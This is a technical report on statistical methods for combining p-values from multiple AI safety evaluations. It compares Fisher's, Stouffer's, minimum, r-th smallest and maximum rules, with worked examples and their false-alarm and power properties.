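# Combining p-values from several safety evaluations of one AI model: when one, most or all tests must fail before the model is flagged

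## A safety evaluation as a statistical test

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a fixed procedure that measures the model's rate of unsafe behaviour. It can be a benchmark (a standard set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers), a red-team exercise (in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output) or a scenario in which the model works as an agent with tools. Developers run many of these before a release. For example, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 had kept high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests, and the same document covers user wellbeing, child safety and bias. A battery is the set of evaluations that a developer or outside evaluator runs on one model before deciding whether to flag it, meaning to restrict it, test it further or not release it.

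Several safety evaluations of one AI model seldom all agree, so somebody has to decide whether one bad result is enough to flag the model or whether most or all of them must be bad. Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem since the 1930s, when they began to combine p-values from separate studies into a single result. Their methods apply to AI models only where each evaluation is itself a statistical test, and evaluators do not always treat it as one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, in the text on *AI Act Documents*, lists sample size, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways a developer can show that its evaluations are sound. NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned in its *New Report* that common ways of analysing benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

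### From prompts to a p-value

The evaluator takes a sample of prompts, sends each one to the model and passes the answer to a judge, which labels it safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, but in large evaluations it is often a second language model. The measured unsafe rate is the share of answers that get the label "unsafe". For M prompts, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

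unsafe rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[judge labels answer i unsafe]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 when it does not.

Another sample of similar prompts would produce a somewhat different count, but the decision concerns the model's true unsafe rate, which is its rate over all the prompts the sample represents. The evaluator therefore sets a tolerated rate and tests the null hypothesis that the true rate does not exceed it. A test assumes the null hypothesis is true until the data provide enough evidence against it. The rest of this report uses this null hypothesis unless stated otherwise. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Other safety problems can also be framed as hypothesis tests. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* treats the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to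 get round a model's safeguards) as a choice between a null and an alternative hypothesis, with a single prompt under test instead of a whole model.

Suppose the tolerated rate is 1% and the judge labels 6 of 200 answers unsafe. The measured rate is 3%, three times what the evaluator tolerates. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would give two unsafe answers in 200 on average, but sometimes none and sometimes four or five. If the answers are independent draws, the number X of unsafe ones follows the binomial distribution:

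P(X = k) = C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200−k)

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 200. The probabilities of zero to five unsafe answers add up to 0.984, so the p-value, which is the probability of six or more, is 0.016. The test is one-sided because only an excess of unsafe answers counts against the model. The null hypothesis also covers rates below 1%, but the calculation uses exactly 1% because six or more unsafe answers would be less likely at any lower rate.

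The null hypothesis can also be that two rates are equal, rather than that one rate is within a fixed tolerance. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in English and five other languages. A judge model labelled 35 of the 375 non-English answers unsafe and none of the 75 English ones. A one-sided Fisher exact test gave p = 0.0013, the probability of a split at least this lopsided if language made no difference. However, the 375 non-English prompts were 75 requests each translated into five languages, so they carry less information than 375 separate requests would.

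### False alarms, misses and power

Before seeing the data, the evaluator sets a threshold called the significance level, by convention usually 0.05. If an evaluation's p-value falls below it, the evaluation counts as a failing test, and the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the model's behaviour is tolerable. In the case above, six unsafe answers make a failing test. Five would have given p = 0.052 and no failure, so relabelling one unsafe answer as safe would change the result.

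A false alarm occurs when the evaluator flags a model that is within tolerance, and a miss occurs when the evaluator fails to flag one that is outside it. A single test at the 5% significance level fails a tolerable model at most 5% of the time. The actual maximum can be lower because unsafe answers come in whole numbers. With 200 prompts and a 1% tolerance, for example, it is 1.6%. The miss rate has no comparable cap and depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it fails a model whose true rate of unsafe answers is a given distance above tolerance.

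| True unsafe rate | Chance of six or more unsafe answers in 200 | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06% | false alarm |
| 1% | 1.6% | false alarm |
| 2% | 21% | correct detection |
| 3% | 56% | correct detection |
| 5% | 94% | correct detection |

A model with twice the tolerated rate would therefore pass about 80% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the test would flag the same model more than 95% of the time.

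Many public benchmarks are closer to the small test than to the large one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. These figures are for comparing two models, which is harder than testing one model against a fixed tolerance, and Kaur does not conclude that small suites are useless. If a model gives no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, which is useful if the tolerance is 1%. The same result is weak evidence about rarer harms, because a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none in 520.

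A model may pass an evaluation only because the evaluation was too small to detect a failure rate above tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the failure rate is at or above tolerance, so certifying a model requires evidence that its failure rate is below tolerance.

### Reading a p-value

A p-value of 0.016 is calculated by assuming that the model is within tolerance, so it does not mean that the model has a 1.6% chance of being within tolerance. That chance depends on how common faulty models are. Among 1,000 models, 950 with a true unsafe rate of exactly 1% and 50 with a rate of 3%, the 200-prompt test would fail about 15 of the tolerable models and 28 of the faulty ones, so roughly a third of the failing models would be tolerable. With the same test and threshold but an even split of tolerable and faulty models, tolerable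 models would make up less than 3% of the failures.

People with statistical training make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, from students to methodology instructors. In one of those studies, two questions tested whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability, and 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists answered both correctly. The mistake can also make a model seem safer than the evidence supports, as when someone reads p = 0.60 as a 60% chance that the model is safe.

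A small p-value can also come from a false assumption elsewhere in the calculation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, not just the hypothesis of interest. The binomial calculation above assumes the judge's labels are correct. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, compares a judge model with human annotators on 500 answers. The judge wrongly labelled 43 answers as unsafe and 3 as safe. All 43 were clear refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic harmlessly.

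Feng and colleagues give the correction for such errors. If the judge catches a share TPR of the unsafe answers and mislabels a share FPR of the safe ones, a model exactly at the tolerated rate will show this rate of unsafe labels:

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × tolerated rate

Suppose a judge catches 98% of unsafe answers and mislabels only 2% of safe ones, a far lower rate than the 43 in 314 in the *SARSteer* comparison. If a model gives unsafe answers at the tolerated rate of 1%, the judge will still label 2.96% of its answers unsafe on average, or about six in 200. Measured against 2.96% instead of 1%, the p-value for six unsafe labels rises from 0.016 to about 0.54, so the result no longer suggests that the model exceeds the tolerated rate.

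The number of prompts can also overstate the effective sample size. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same template. If each template has ten prompts and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, then by the standard formula that Kaur uses, 200 prompts are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. A model's answer to the same prompt can also change between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts under 20 configurations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer). A single run agreed with the majority label of the 20 for only 92.5% of prompts.

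The American Statistical Association advises against basing a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold (Retraction Watch, 2016). Flagging a model is close to being such a decision. The case for a threshold goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule that controls how often errors occur over many uses, whereas Ronald Fisher saw the p-value as a graded measure of the evidence in one case. An evaluator who must judge many models has good reason to want Neyman and Pearson's guarantee. But a yes-or-no result leaves out how strong the evidence was, and more of this information is lost when there are several evaluations.

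### Five results, three flags

As a running example, suppose an evaluator runs five evaluations on one model and obtains the p-values 0.004, 0.03, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.05, only the first two evaluations fail.

Whether two failures out of five are enough to flag the model depends on the rule. An r-of-K flag is triggered when the model fails at least r of K evaluations. It is called the one-fail flag when r = 1, the majority flag when r is more than half of K, and the all-fail flag when r = K. The table applies these three flags to the running example. It also shows how often each would flag a model exactly at the tolerated rate on all five evaluations, if the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

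| Flag | Failing tests needed | Running example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fail | 1 or more | up | 22.6% |
| Majority | 3 or more | down | 0.12% |
| All-fail | 5 | down | about 1 in 3.2 million |

A model that has a 0.05 probability of failing each of five independent tests passes all five with probability 0.95^5, or 0.774, so it fails at least one 22.6% of the time. The probability that it fails three or more is 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5, or 0.00116. The probability that it fails all five is 0.05^5.

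None of the three flags therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%. With five tests, the one-fail flag's rate is more than four times that, and with 20 tests it is 64%. These figures assume that each test has a false-alarm rate of the full 5%. Five 200-prompt tests like the one above, each with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, would raise the one-fail flag on a model at the tolerated rate about 8% of the time. An evaluator who switches to the majority flag and keeps the 0.05 threshold almost eliminates false alarms, perhaps unintentionally, but also increases misses.

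A split result is also weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, which is higher than that of most safety benchmarks. Both studies reach significance 64% of the time, and exactly one does 32% of the time. Counting significant results can also miss evidence that the studies provide together. In another of their examples, five studies of the same hypothesis each have p = 0.10. A count of failing tests would be zero out of five, but Fisher's formula for combining p-values gives an overall p-value of 0.01. In the running example, the count treats p-values of 0.06 and 0.60 the same, and gives 0.004 no more weight than 0.03.

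This analysis relies on two assumptions. The first, independence, is that for a model in a given true state, the chance errors of one evaluation carry no information about those of another. The false-alarm rates in the table depend on this assumption, which may not hold when evaluations share a judge or a stock of prompts. The second, the common-test assumption, is that all the evaluations test the same hypothesis about the model. Without it, five p-values may concern five different hypotheses. For example, a model that insults its users but refuses to help with weapons can fail one evaluation and pass another with no chance error in either.

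## Five rules for combining independent p-values

An evaluator can combine the K p-values into one overall p-value and compare it with 0.05 instead of counting failing tests. Five rules for doing this appeared between 1931 and 1951, and they include recalibrated versions of the one-fail, majority and all-fail flags. All five test the global null, the hypothesis that the model is within tolerance on all K evaluations.

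All five rules assume that if a model is exactly at the tolerated rate, its p-value on an evaluation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less and a 30% chance of being 0.3 or less. If the evaluations are independent, we can then calculate how often any combination of K p-values would look extreme by chance. A model safer than the tolerance tends to have larger p-values, so it causes fewer false alarms.

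### Fisher's sum of logarithms

Ronald Fisher added his rule to the 1932 edition of the textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. His reason was that sometimes few or none of a set of tests are significant individually, yet their p-values are "on the whole lower than would often have been obtained by chance" (quoted in Cousins 2008, *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*). Karl Pearson published the same test independently in 1933, and learned of Fisher's version from his son Egon only after the printer had typeset his paper.

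Fisher measured the joint evidence by the product of the p-values. The product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a small result even when none of them is unusual. Five p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.03, for example. Fisher therefore took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with a known distribution:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

For a single evaluation, −2 ln p exceeds x exactly when p is below e^(−x/2). Under the global null this happens with probability e^(−x/2), which is also the probability that a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x. The sum of independent chi-squared variables is also chi-squared, with degrees of freedom equal to the sum of theirs, so X has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

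For five evaluations, the tables in Santos, Brilhante and Mendonça (2024), in *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values*, put the 5% critical value at 18.307. The running example has the p-values 0.004, 0.03, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.60, which give X = 27.92, well above that. The exact overall p-value follows from the product q and its logarithm L = −ln q:

overall p = q × (1 + L + L²/2! + L³/3! + L⁴/4!)

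Here q is 0.000000864, L is 13.96 and the term in brackets is about 2,149, so the overall p-value is 0.0019. For the five p-values of 0.5, the same formula gives 0.73, which is no evidence against the model.

### Stouffer's sum of normal scores

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues published their rule in a footnote to a 1949 study of American soldiers. They wanted to know whether men with a better attitude had a better chance of promotion, and they had three separate results to combine. The rule converts each p-value into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its right. It then adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number:

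Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

Under the global null, each z-score has a standard normal distribution. The sum of K independent scores has variance K, so dividing the sum by √K gives a standard normal variable. In the running example, the scores are 2.65, 1.88, 1.55, 0.84 and −0.25. They add up to 6.68, which gives Z = 2.99 and an overall p-value of 0.0014.

Stouffer's rule makes it easy to give some evaluations more weight than others. The formula becomes

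Z = (w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K) / √(w₁² + … + w_K²)

Lipták (1958), in *On the combination of independent tests*, proved that any choice of weights is the best one for some combination problem, so the proof doesn't determine which weights to use. Cousins reports that Lipták advised choosing weights that reflect each test's efficiency, which in simple cases means using the square root of the sample size. The choice of weights can determine whether a model is flagged. Suppose four of the evaluations in the running example used 200 prompts each and the remaining one used 2,000. If the large evaluation is the one with p = 0.004, the overall p-value falls to 0.0005. If it is the one with p = 0.60, the overall p-value rises to 0.051 and the model is not flagged. An evaluator should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results.

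Fisher's and Stouffer's rules give similar answers for the running example, but they treat good results differently. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, points out that once some of the p-values have pushed Fisher's sum past its critical value, no further result can bring it back down, because a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum but cannot reduce it. In the running example the three smallest p-values already give 23.7, so Fisher's rule flags the model whatever its results on the other two evaluations. Under Stouffer's rule, a large negative z-score can cancel positive ones. Suppose the fifth evaluation had 2,000 prompts and a tolerance of 1%, or 20 unsafe answers, and the model gave only seven. Its p-value would be about 0.9998 and its z-score −3.49, and Stouffer's overall p-value would rise from 0.0014 to 0.062.

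A very clean result on a large evaluation can reasonably offset poor results on the others if all five measure one tendency of the model (the common-test assumption), because it is good evidence that the tendency is weak. But if the evaluations measure separate dangers, good results on weapons should not cancel out failures on child safety.

Counts of unsafe answers cause a more technical problem for Stouffer's rule. A model that gives no unsafe answers has a p-value of exactly 1, because every possible count is at least zero. Its z-score is then minus infinity, so the rule cannot flag the model, however badly it fails the other tests. A model with a true rate of 1% would give no unsafe answers in 200 prompts 13% of the time. Van Zwet and Oosterhoff (1967), in *On the combination of independent test statistics*, note that rules of this kind are valid only for test statistics that vary continuously,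 and that other statisticians had proposed repairs for counts. One common repair is the mid-p-value, which includes only half the probability of the observed result. In this example, it would change the p-value from 1 to 0.93 and the z-score to −1.5. Fisher's rule works without a repair, but with counts its real false-alarm rate is somewhat below 5%.

### The smallest, the largest and the r-th smallest p-value

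In 1931, L. H. C. Tippett proposed using only the smallest p-value and correcting it for the number of tests. In 1951, Bryan Wilkinson extended this to the r-th smallest p-value for any r, including the largest p-value. These rules correspond to the r-of-K flags because at least r evaluations have p-values at or below a threshold t exactly when the r-th smallest p-value is at or below t.

The null distribution comes from the binomial distribution. Under the global null, each of the K p-values has probability t of being at or below t, so the number that are has a binomial distribution. The r-th smallest p-value is therefore at or below t with probability

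P = Σ C(K, j) × t^j × (1 − t)^(K−j), summed from j = r to j = K

Differentiating with respect to t gives two terms for each j, and one of them cancels against a term for the next j. A single term remains:

density = K! / ((r − 1)! (K − r)!) × t^(r−1) × (1 − t)^(K−r)

This is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters r and K − r + 1. Tippett's rule is the case r = 1, where the sum equals Tippett's correction, 1 − (1 − t)^K. The maximum rule is the case r = K, where only the term t^K is left, which is the null distribution of the maximum.

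To get an overall p-value, the evaluator substitutes the observed r-th smallest p-value for t. In the running example, the third smallest is 0.06, so the overall p-value is 0.0020, the probability that three or more of five independent p-values are at or below 0.06. The evaluator can also work backwards from an overall false-alarm rate of 5% to the per-test threshold.

| r (of K = 5) | Per-test threshold for 5% overall | r-th smallest p-value in the running example | Overall p-value | Flag |
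|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minimum) | 0.0102 | 0.004 | 0.020 | up |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.03 | 0.0085 | up |
| 3 (majority) | 0.189 | 0.06 | 0.0020 | up |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.20 | 0.0067 | up |
| 5 (maximum) | 0.549 | 0.60 | 0.078 | down |

The majority rule does not flag the model at the usual threshold of 0.05, where its false-alarm rate is only 0.12%. Raising the threshold to 0.189 brings that rate up to the allowed 5% and catches more faulty models. At this threshold, three of the five evaluations fail, so the model is flagged.

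The all-fail flag's threshold of 0.549 seems strangely high, because a model at the tolerated rate typically produces a p-value of about 0.5. Five p-values of 0.5 would raise this flag, with an overall p-value of 0.5^5, or 0.031. This calculation is correct, because a tolerable model rarely gets p-values of 0.5 or less on all five independent evaluations. But Fisher's rule gives 0.73 for the same results and Stouffer's gives 0.50. An evaluator would have trouble explaining to a developer why five unremarkable results amount to a failure.

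All these thresholds assume that each p-value comes from a single run. Santos and colleagues calculate what happens when an experimenter runs a test twice and reports only the smaller p-value. If one of five p-values is selected this way, the critical value for Fisher's sum rises from 18.3 to 19.4, and if three are, it rises to 21.8. For the minimum rule, one such p-value has the same effect as a sixth evaluation and lowers the threshold from 0.0102 to 0.0085. A red team that tries two methods of attack and reports the more successful one needs this correction. A developer who reruns an evaluation and reports the safer result adds misses instead of false alarms.

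### Why no rule is best for every model

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining independent tests of significance*, showed that no single way of combining p-values is best in general. Hardly anyone would dispute that if a rule flags a model for one set of p-values, it should also flag the model when some of those p-values are smaller and none is larger. All five rules meet this requirement. Birnbaum proved that every rule that meets it is the most powerful one available against some pattern of departures from the global null. The choice among the five therefore depends on what kind of fault the evaluator expects.

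Some of those patterns are very unrealistic, however, and a second requirement narrows the choice of rules. A test is admissible if no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects every kind of departure at least as well and at least one kind better. Owen explains that for test statistics from an exponential family, a class that includes normal scores and binomial counts, an admissible test must have a convex set of unflagged results. This means that any weighted average of two unflagged results must also be unflagged.

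The maximum rule breaks this condition. With two evaluations and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags a model when both p-values are below 0.224, that is, when both z-scores are above 0.76. It does not flag a model with scores of 3 and 0.5, or one with scores of 0.5 and 3, but it does flag a model with their average, 1.75 on both evaluations. Stouffer's rule treats the three cases alike because the scores always add up to 3.5, and it flags all of them.

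Van Zwet and Oosterhoff show where the convexity condition comes from. When the scores are normal and the evaluator is testing for one specific pattern of faults, the most powerful test flags a model if a weighted sum of the scores is high enough. The boundary between flagged and unflagged results is then a straight line for two evaluations and a flat surface for more. A test that does best on average over several possible patterns has a curved boundary, but its unflagged region is still convex. In their setting, a test is admissible if and only if its unflagged region is convex and it meets Birnbaum's first requirement.

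Fisher's, Stouffer's and Tippett's rules pass in this setting. Every rule based on the r-th smallest p-value with r above 1 fails, including the majority and all-fail flags. This is a serious objection to using those flags to test the global null, because for each of them a better test exists with the same false-alarm rate. It does not show how much power an evaluator would gain by switching, and it does not apply to an evaluator testing a different hypothesis, that several evaluations reveal real faults.

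### Which patterns of faults each rule detects

We can compare the rules by how many prompts each needs. If a model is outside tolerance on an evaluation, the p-value shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of prompts n grows, and −(2/n) × ln p approaches a constant called the exact slope. A combined p-value also has an exact slope. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022) explain in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* that the ratio of two rules' slopes gives the ratio of the sample sizes they need to reach the same very small significance level, so a rule with twice the slope needs half as many prompts.

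Ramon Littell and Leroy Folks proved in the early 1970s that Fisher's rule has the largest possible slope. When the evaluations are equally large, this is the sum of their separate slopes. Stouffer's rule and the minimum do not always reach it. The table applies the definition to five equally large evaluations, where each evaluation with a real fault has slope c and the model is exactly at tolerance on the rest.

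| Evaluations with a real fault | Fisher | Stouffer | Minimum | Third smallest | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | c | 0.2c | c | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3c | 1.8c | c | 3c | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 5c | 5c | c | 3c | 5c |

Fisher's rule is at least as good as every other rule in each row. Stouffer's rule needs five times as many prompts as Fisher's to find a single fault, because the four ordinary scores dilute the extreme one. The minimum rule does no better when more evaluations show the same fault. A slope of zero means that extra prompts do not drive the overall p-value towards zero. This happens to the third smallest p-value when there is only one fault, because that p-value comes from an evaluation on which the model is within tolerance, however large the faulty evaluation becomes.

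Safety benchmarks with a few hundred prompts are far from this limit, and the ranking of the rules changes when samples are limited. Fang and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 80 tests in which between 10% and 70% had a real effect. Fisher's rule was the most powerful when more than half the tests had a real effect. Below about 30%, newer versions that add up only the smaller p-values were clearly more powerful. When only one of ten tests had a real effect, the rule that uses only the smallest p-value was among the best.

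Stouffer's rule has the strongest case when a fault shows up equally on every evaluation. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, derive the most powerful rule for particular alternatives from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best test compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. If the evaluations produce normal scores and the fault shifts them all by the same amount, the best rule is Stouffer's. The common-test assumption is close to this when the evaluations are of similar size. Owen calculated power for 16 tests, using versions of the rules that detect effects in either direction, and found the same ordering. Stouffer's version did best when all 16 effects were real, but it lost power quickly as that number fell, and it lost the most when one effect pointed the other way.

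Fisher's rule suits faults of uneven strength. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that it is the most powerful rule when the p-values of a faulty model follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and 1, where a is below 1. If a = 0.5, 10% of the p-values are below 0.01, compared with 1% for a tolerable model, but 29% are above 0.5. Such a model fails some evaluations badly and looks normal on others. In Owen's calculations, the version based on Fisher's rule performed best when a moderate number of the 16 effects were real, and was close to the best when nearly all of them were.

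The minimum p-value should be well suited to detecting a single severe fault, but it has less theoretical support than one might expect. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy could derive it as the best rule only from an awkward alternative, in which one p-value is surprisingly small and all the others are random numbers between that value and 1. The evaluations would then not be independent, and the paper concludes that the rule "seems very difficult to justify in practice". This seems too harsh for safety testing. The simulations with one real effect in ten suggest that a rule can be close to the best without being exactly optimal, and Birnbaum found that both Tippett's and Fisher's methods have an optimal property for one common testing problem. The minimum also shows which evaluation caused the flag, which a sum does not.

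Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from different test problems. Cousins notes that in 1978 a psychology review called Stouffer's method the most serviceable across the largest range of conditions, while a statistical paper on chi-squared tests found it hard to recommend "in any circumstance". Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found a similar reversal when combining p-values from F-tests alone. Fisher's rule was the most powerful when the true distribution gave larger values than the null hypothesis predicted. When they swapped the two hypotheses, Fisher's rule did poorly and the minimum p-value could hardly detect the difference.

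Scores are roughly normal in large evaluations that count unsafe answers, so the results for normal scores are the most relevant. They favour Stouffer's rule if a fault is likely to affect the whole battery and Fisher's if it may affect only part of it. An evaluator who does not know which to expect risks less by using Fisher's.

### Choosing r

Because of the admissibility objection, the r-th ordered p-value needs its own justification. *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* (Song and Tseng, 2014) gives one from genetics. Song and Tseng wanted to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of tissue samples, such as two types of brain tumour, and had several studies of each gene. Fisher's, Stouffer's and Tippett's rules can pick out a gene because of one extreme study, and the maximum rule can reject a good candidate because of one poor study.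 Requiring evidence from most of the studies avoids both problems.

Song and Tseng illustrate this with four invented genes, each with p-values from five studies. The table gives the overall p-value under each rule.

| Five p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Minimum | Fourth smallest | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 five times | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻²⁰ once, 0.9 four times | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.92 | 0.59 |
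| 0.25 five times | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 four times, 0.9 once | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.59 |

The bottom row illustrates their main argument. Four studies agree and one does not, and only the rule based on the fourth smallest p-value detects the gene. They suggest such cases are common because laboratory measurements are noisy and a low-quality study is sometimes included.

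Song and Tseng would usually prefer not to detect the gene with one p-value of 10⁻²⁰, since an effect in one study out of five may be peculiar to that study. For an AI model, the same pattern would mean that one evaluation had found a fault beyond reasonable doubt, and a rule that returned a combined p-value of 0.92 would be dangerous. The genetic argument applies to AI models only if a lone failure is more likely to come from a defective evaluation than from the model. This can happen, for example, when a judge model mislabels refusals as unsafe. But an evaluator who suspects it can read the answers that caused the failure, which takes far less work than repeating a genetic study.

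Song and Tseng recommend choosing r based on the scientific question if possible, and otherwise offer two methods that use the data. The first counts how many genes the rule detects at each value of r. Because small values detect many genes by chance, the method shuffles the p-values among the genes within each study 100 times, counts the detections after each shuffle and subtracts the average from the original count. It then chooses the r with the largest remaining count. The second method starts at r = K and lowers r one step at a time as long as this strengthens the link between the detected genes and groups of genes that probably play a part in the disease.

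For seven studies of brain cancer, both methods gave r = 5. Two of the seven studies contributed to almost none of the detected genes, and a separate quality check had already marked the same two as doubtful. For nine studies of depression, Song and Tseng chose r = 7 because they preferred r to be as large as possible, although r = 6 did slightly better on both criteria. For 16 studies of diabetes, they chose r = 12, with less clear support.

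These methods need thousands of genes that have all gone through the same studies. An evaluator with one new model has nothing comparable, and even a developer with records of earlier models would have dozens of cases at most. For a safety battery, the evaluator has to choose r by judging how a real fault would appear and how often an evaluation goes wrong.

The evaluator also has to make that judgement before seeing the p-values. If an evaluator calculates all five versions and flags the model whenever any of them is below 0.05, the false-alarm rate for five independent tests is 16.5% instead of 5%. In the running example, choosing the smallest overall p-value would mean reporting r = 3, at 0.0020. Song and Tseng tried choosing the r that gave each gene its smallest p-value, and found the results unstable and hard to interpret.

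Their rule, which uses the r-th smallest p-value, is closely related to vote counting. Vote counting fixes the threshold, usually at 0.05, and counts the studies below it, whereas their rule fixes the count and finds the threshold needed to reach it. The difference matters when the individual tests are weak. Suppose a faulty model has a 40% chance of failing each evaluation at the 0.05 threshold. The majority flag then becomes less likely to catch it as evaluations are added, falling from 32% with five to 17% with 21 and 2% with 101, because the share of failing tests settles at 40%, below the half needed. With five evaluations and the recalibrated threshold of 0.189, the majority flag would catch the same model about 83% of the time if the scores are normally distributed.

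Song and Tseng prove that the power of their rule approaches 100% as the number of studies grows, if r grows in proportion. The rule also did better than vote counting in their simulations. They acknowledge two major limitations. First, their methods for choosing r do not always give a clear answer, although slightly different values of r usually lead to similar results. Second, the null hypothesis is still that none of the studies has a real effect, so a small overall p-value for r = 3 does not establish that three of them do.

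## What "at least one", "most" and "all" claim about the model

All five rules test the global null, so a small overall p-value is evidence only that the model's true unsafe rate is above tolerance on at least one evaluation. Claiming that the rate is above tolerance on most or all evaluations requires testing a different null hypothesis, and the evidence for that claim is usually much weaker.

The first hypothetical gene in Song and Tseng has a p-value of 0.1 in each of five studies, which the maximum rule combines into an overall p-value of 0.00001. This is the probability that all five studies would give p-values of 0.1 or less if there were no real effect in any of them. The evidence that all five effects are real is no stronger than 0.1, because if only four were real, the fifth study would still give a p-value of 0.1 or less one time in ten.

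Song and Tseng define separate alternative hypotheses for a gene with an effect in at least one study, in most studies and in all studies. A gene with an effect in two of five studies fits neither their null hypothesis nor the "most" and "all" alternatives, yet a rule meant for "most" can still select it.

The table shows how often an r-of-K flag leads to a wrong claim when its threshold comes from the global null. Each row assumes the model has one fewer real fault than the claim requires. These faults are so severe that their tests always fail, and the model is exactly at tolerance on the remaining evaluations, which are independent.

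| Claim about five evaluations | Threshold from the global null | Chance of a wrong claim | Threshold that limits this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 real fault | 0.0102 | 5% | 0.0102 |
| At least 2 | 0.076 | 27% | 0.0127 |
| At least 3 | 0.189 | 47% | 0.0170 |
| At least 4 | 0.343 | 57% | 0.0253 |
| All 5 | 0.549 | 55% | 0.05 |

For example, if the model has two severe faults, the claim that it has at least three is false. The model is still flagged if any of the other three p-values is at or below 0.189, which happens with probability 1 − 0.811³, or 47%. The two thresholds are the same for "at least one" and differ by a factor of eleven for "all".

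### Testing for at least one fault and for all

The one-fail flag is a union-intersection test, a method Roy (1953) developed in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* for problems with several normally distributed variables. The null hypothesis is an intersection, meaning that all the component hypotheses are true, and the test rejects it if any component test rejects. Purdue University's *Hypothesis Testing* derives the ordinary two-sided t test this way. A mean equals 50 only if it is both at most 50 and at least 50, so rejecting either of those hypotheses rejects the equality. Because each component test can falsely reject, both are usually run at 2.5% to keep the total at 5%. For the same reason, the one-fail flag with five evaluations needs the stricter threshold of 0.0102 for each evaluation.

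An intersection-union test reverses both parts. Its null hypothesis is a union, meaning that at least one of the component null hypotheses is true, and the test rejects it only if every component test rejects. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is within tolerance on at least one evaluation, so rejecting it establishes a real fault on all of them. The overall p-value is the largest of the K p-values, with no conversion. It is 0.1 for the invented gene and 0.60 for the running example.

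Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that became a journal article in 1982, proved that each component test can use the full significance level α. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. Then the model is within tolerance on at least one evaluation; call it evaluation i. The evaluator claims that all K are faulty only if all K tests reject, and test i is one of them. Therefore

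P(all K tests reject) ≤ P(test i rejects) ≤ α

The argument makes no assumptions about the other tests, so they need not be independent of test i and may share prompts or a judge with it. It also requires no correction for K. A one-fail flag needs that correction because every additional test is another chance to reject by luck. An intersection-union test flags the model only if every test rejects, so an additional test can't make a flag more likely.

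Berger also showed that the limit is exact under mild conditions. The probability of a wrong claim approaches α when one component hypothesis is only just true and the others are false by a wide margin. Using Erich Lehmann's 1952 theorem, Berger added that under stricter conditions the test is the most powerful monotone test, meaning the most powerful one that meets Birnbaum's requirement that smaller p-values never undo a rejection. Statisticians have found more powerful tests without this property, but *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that they can lead to counterintuitive conclusions.

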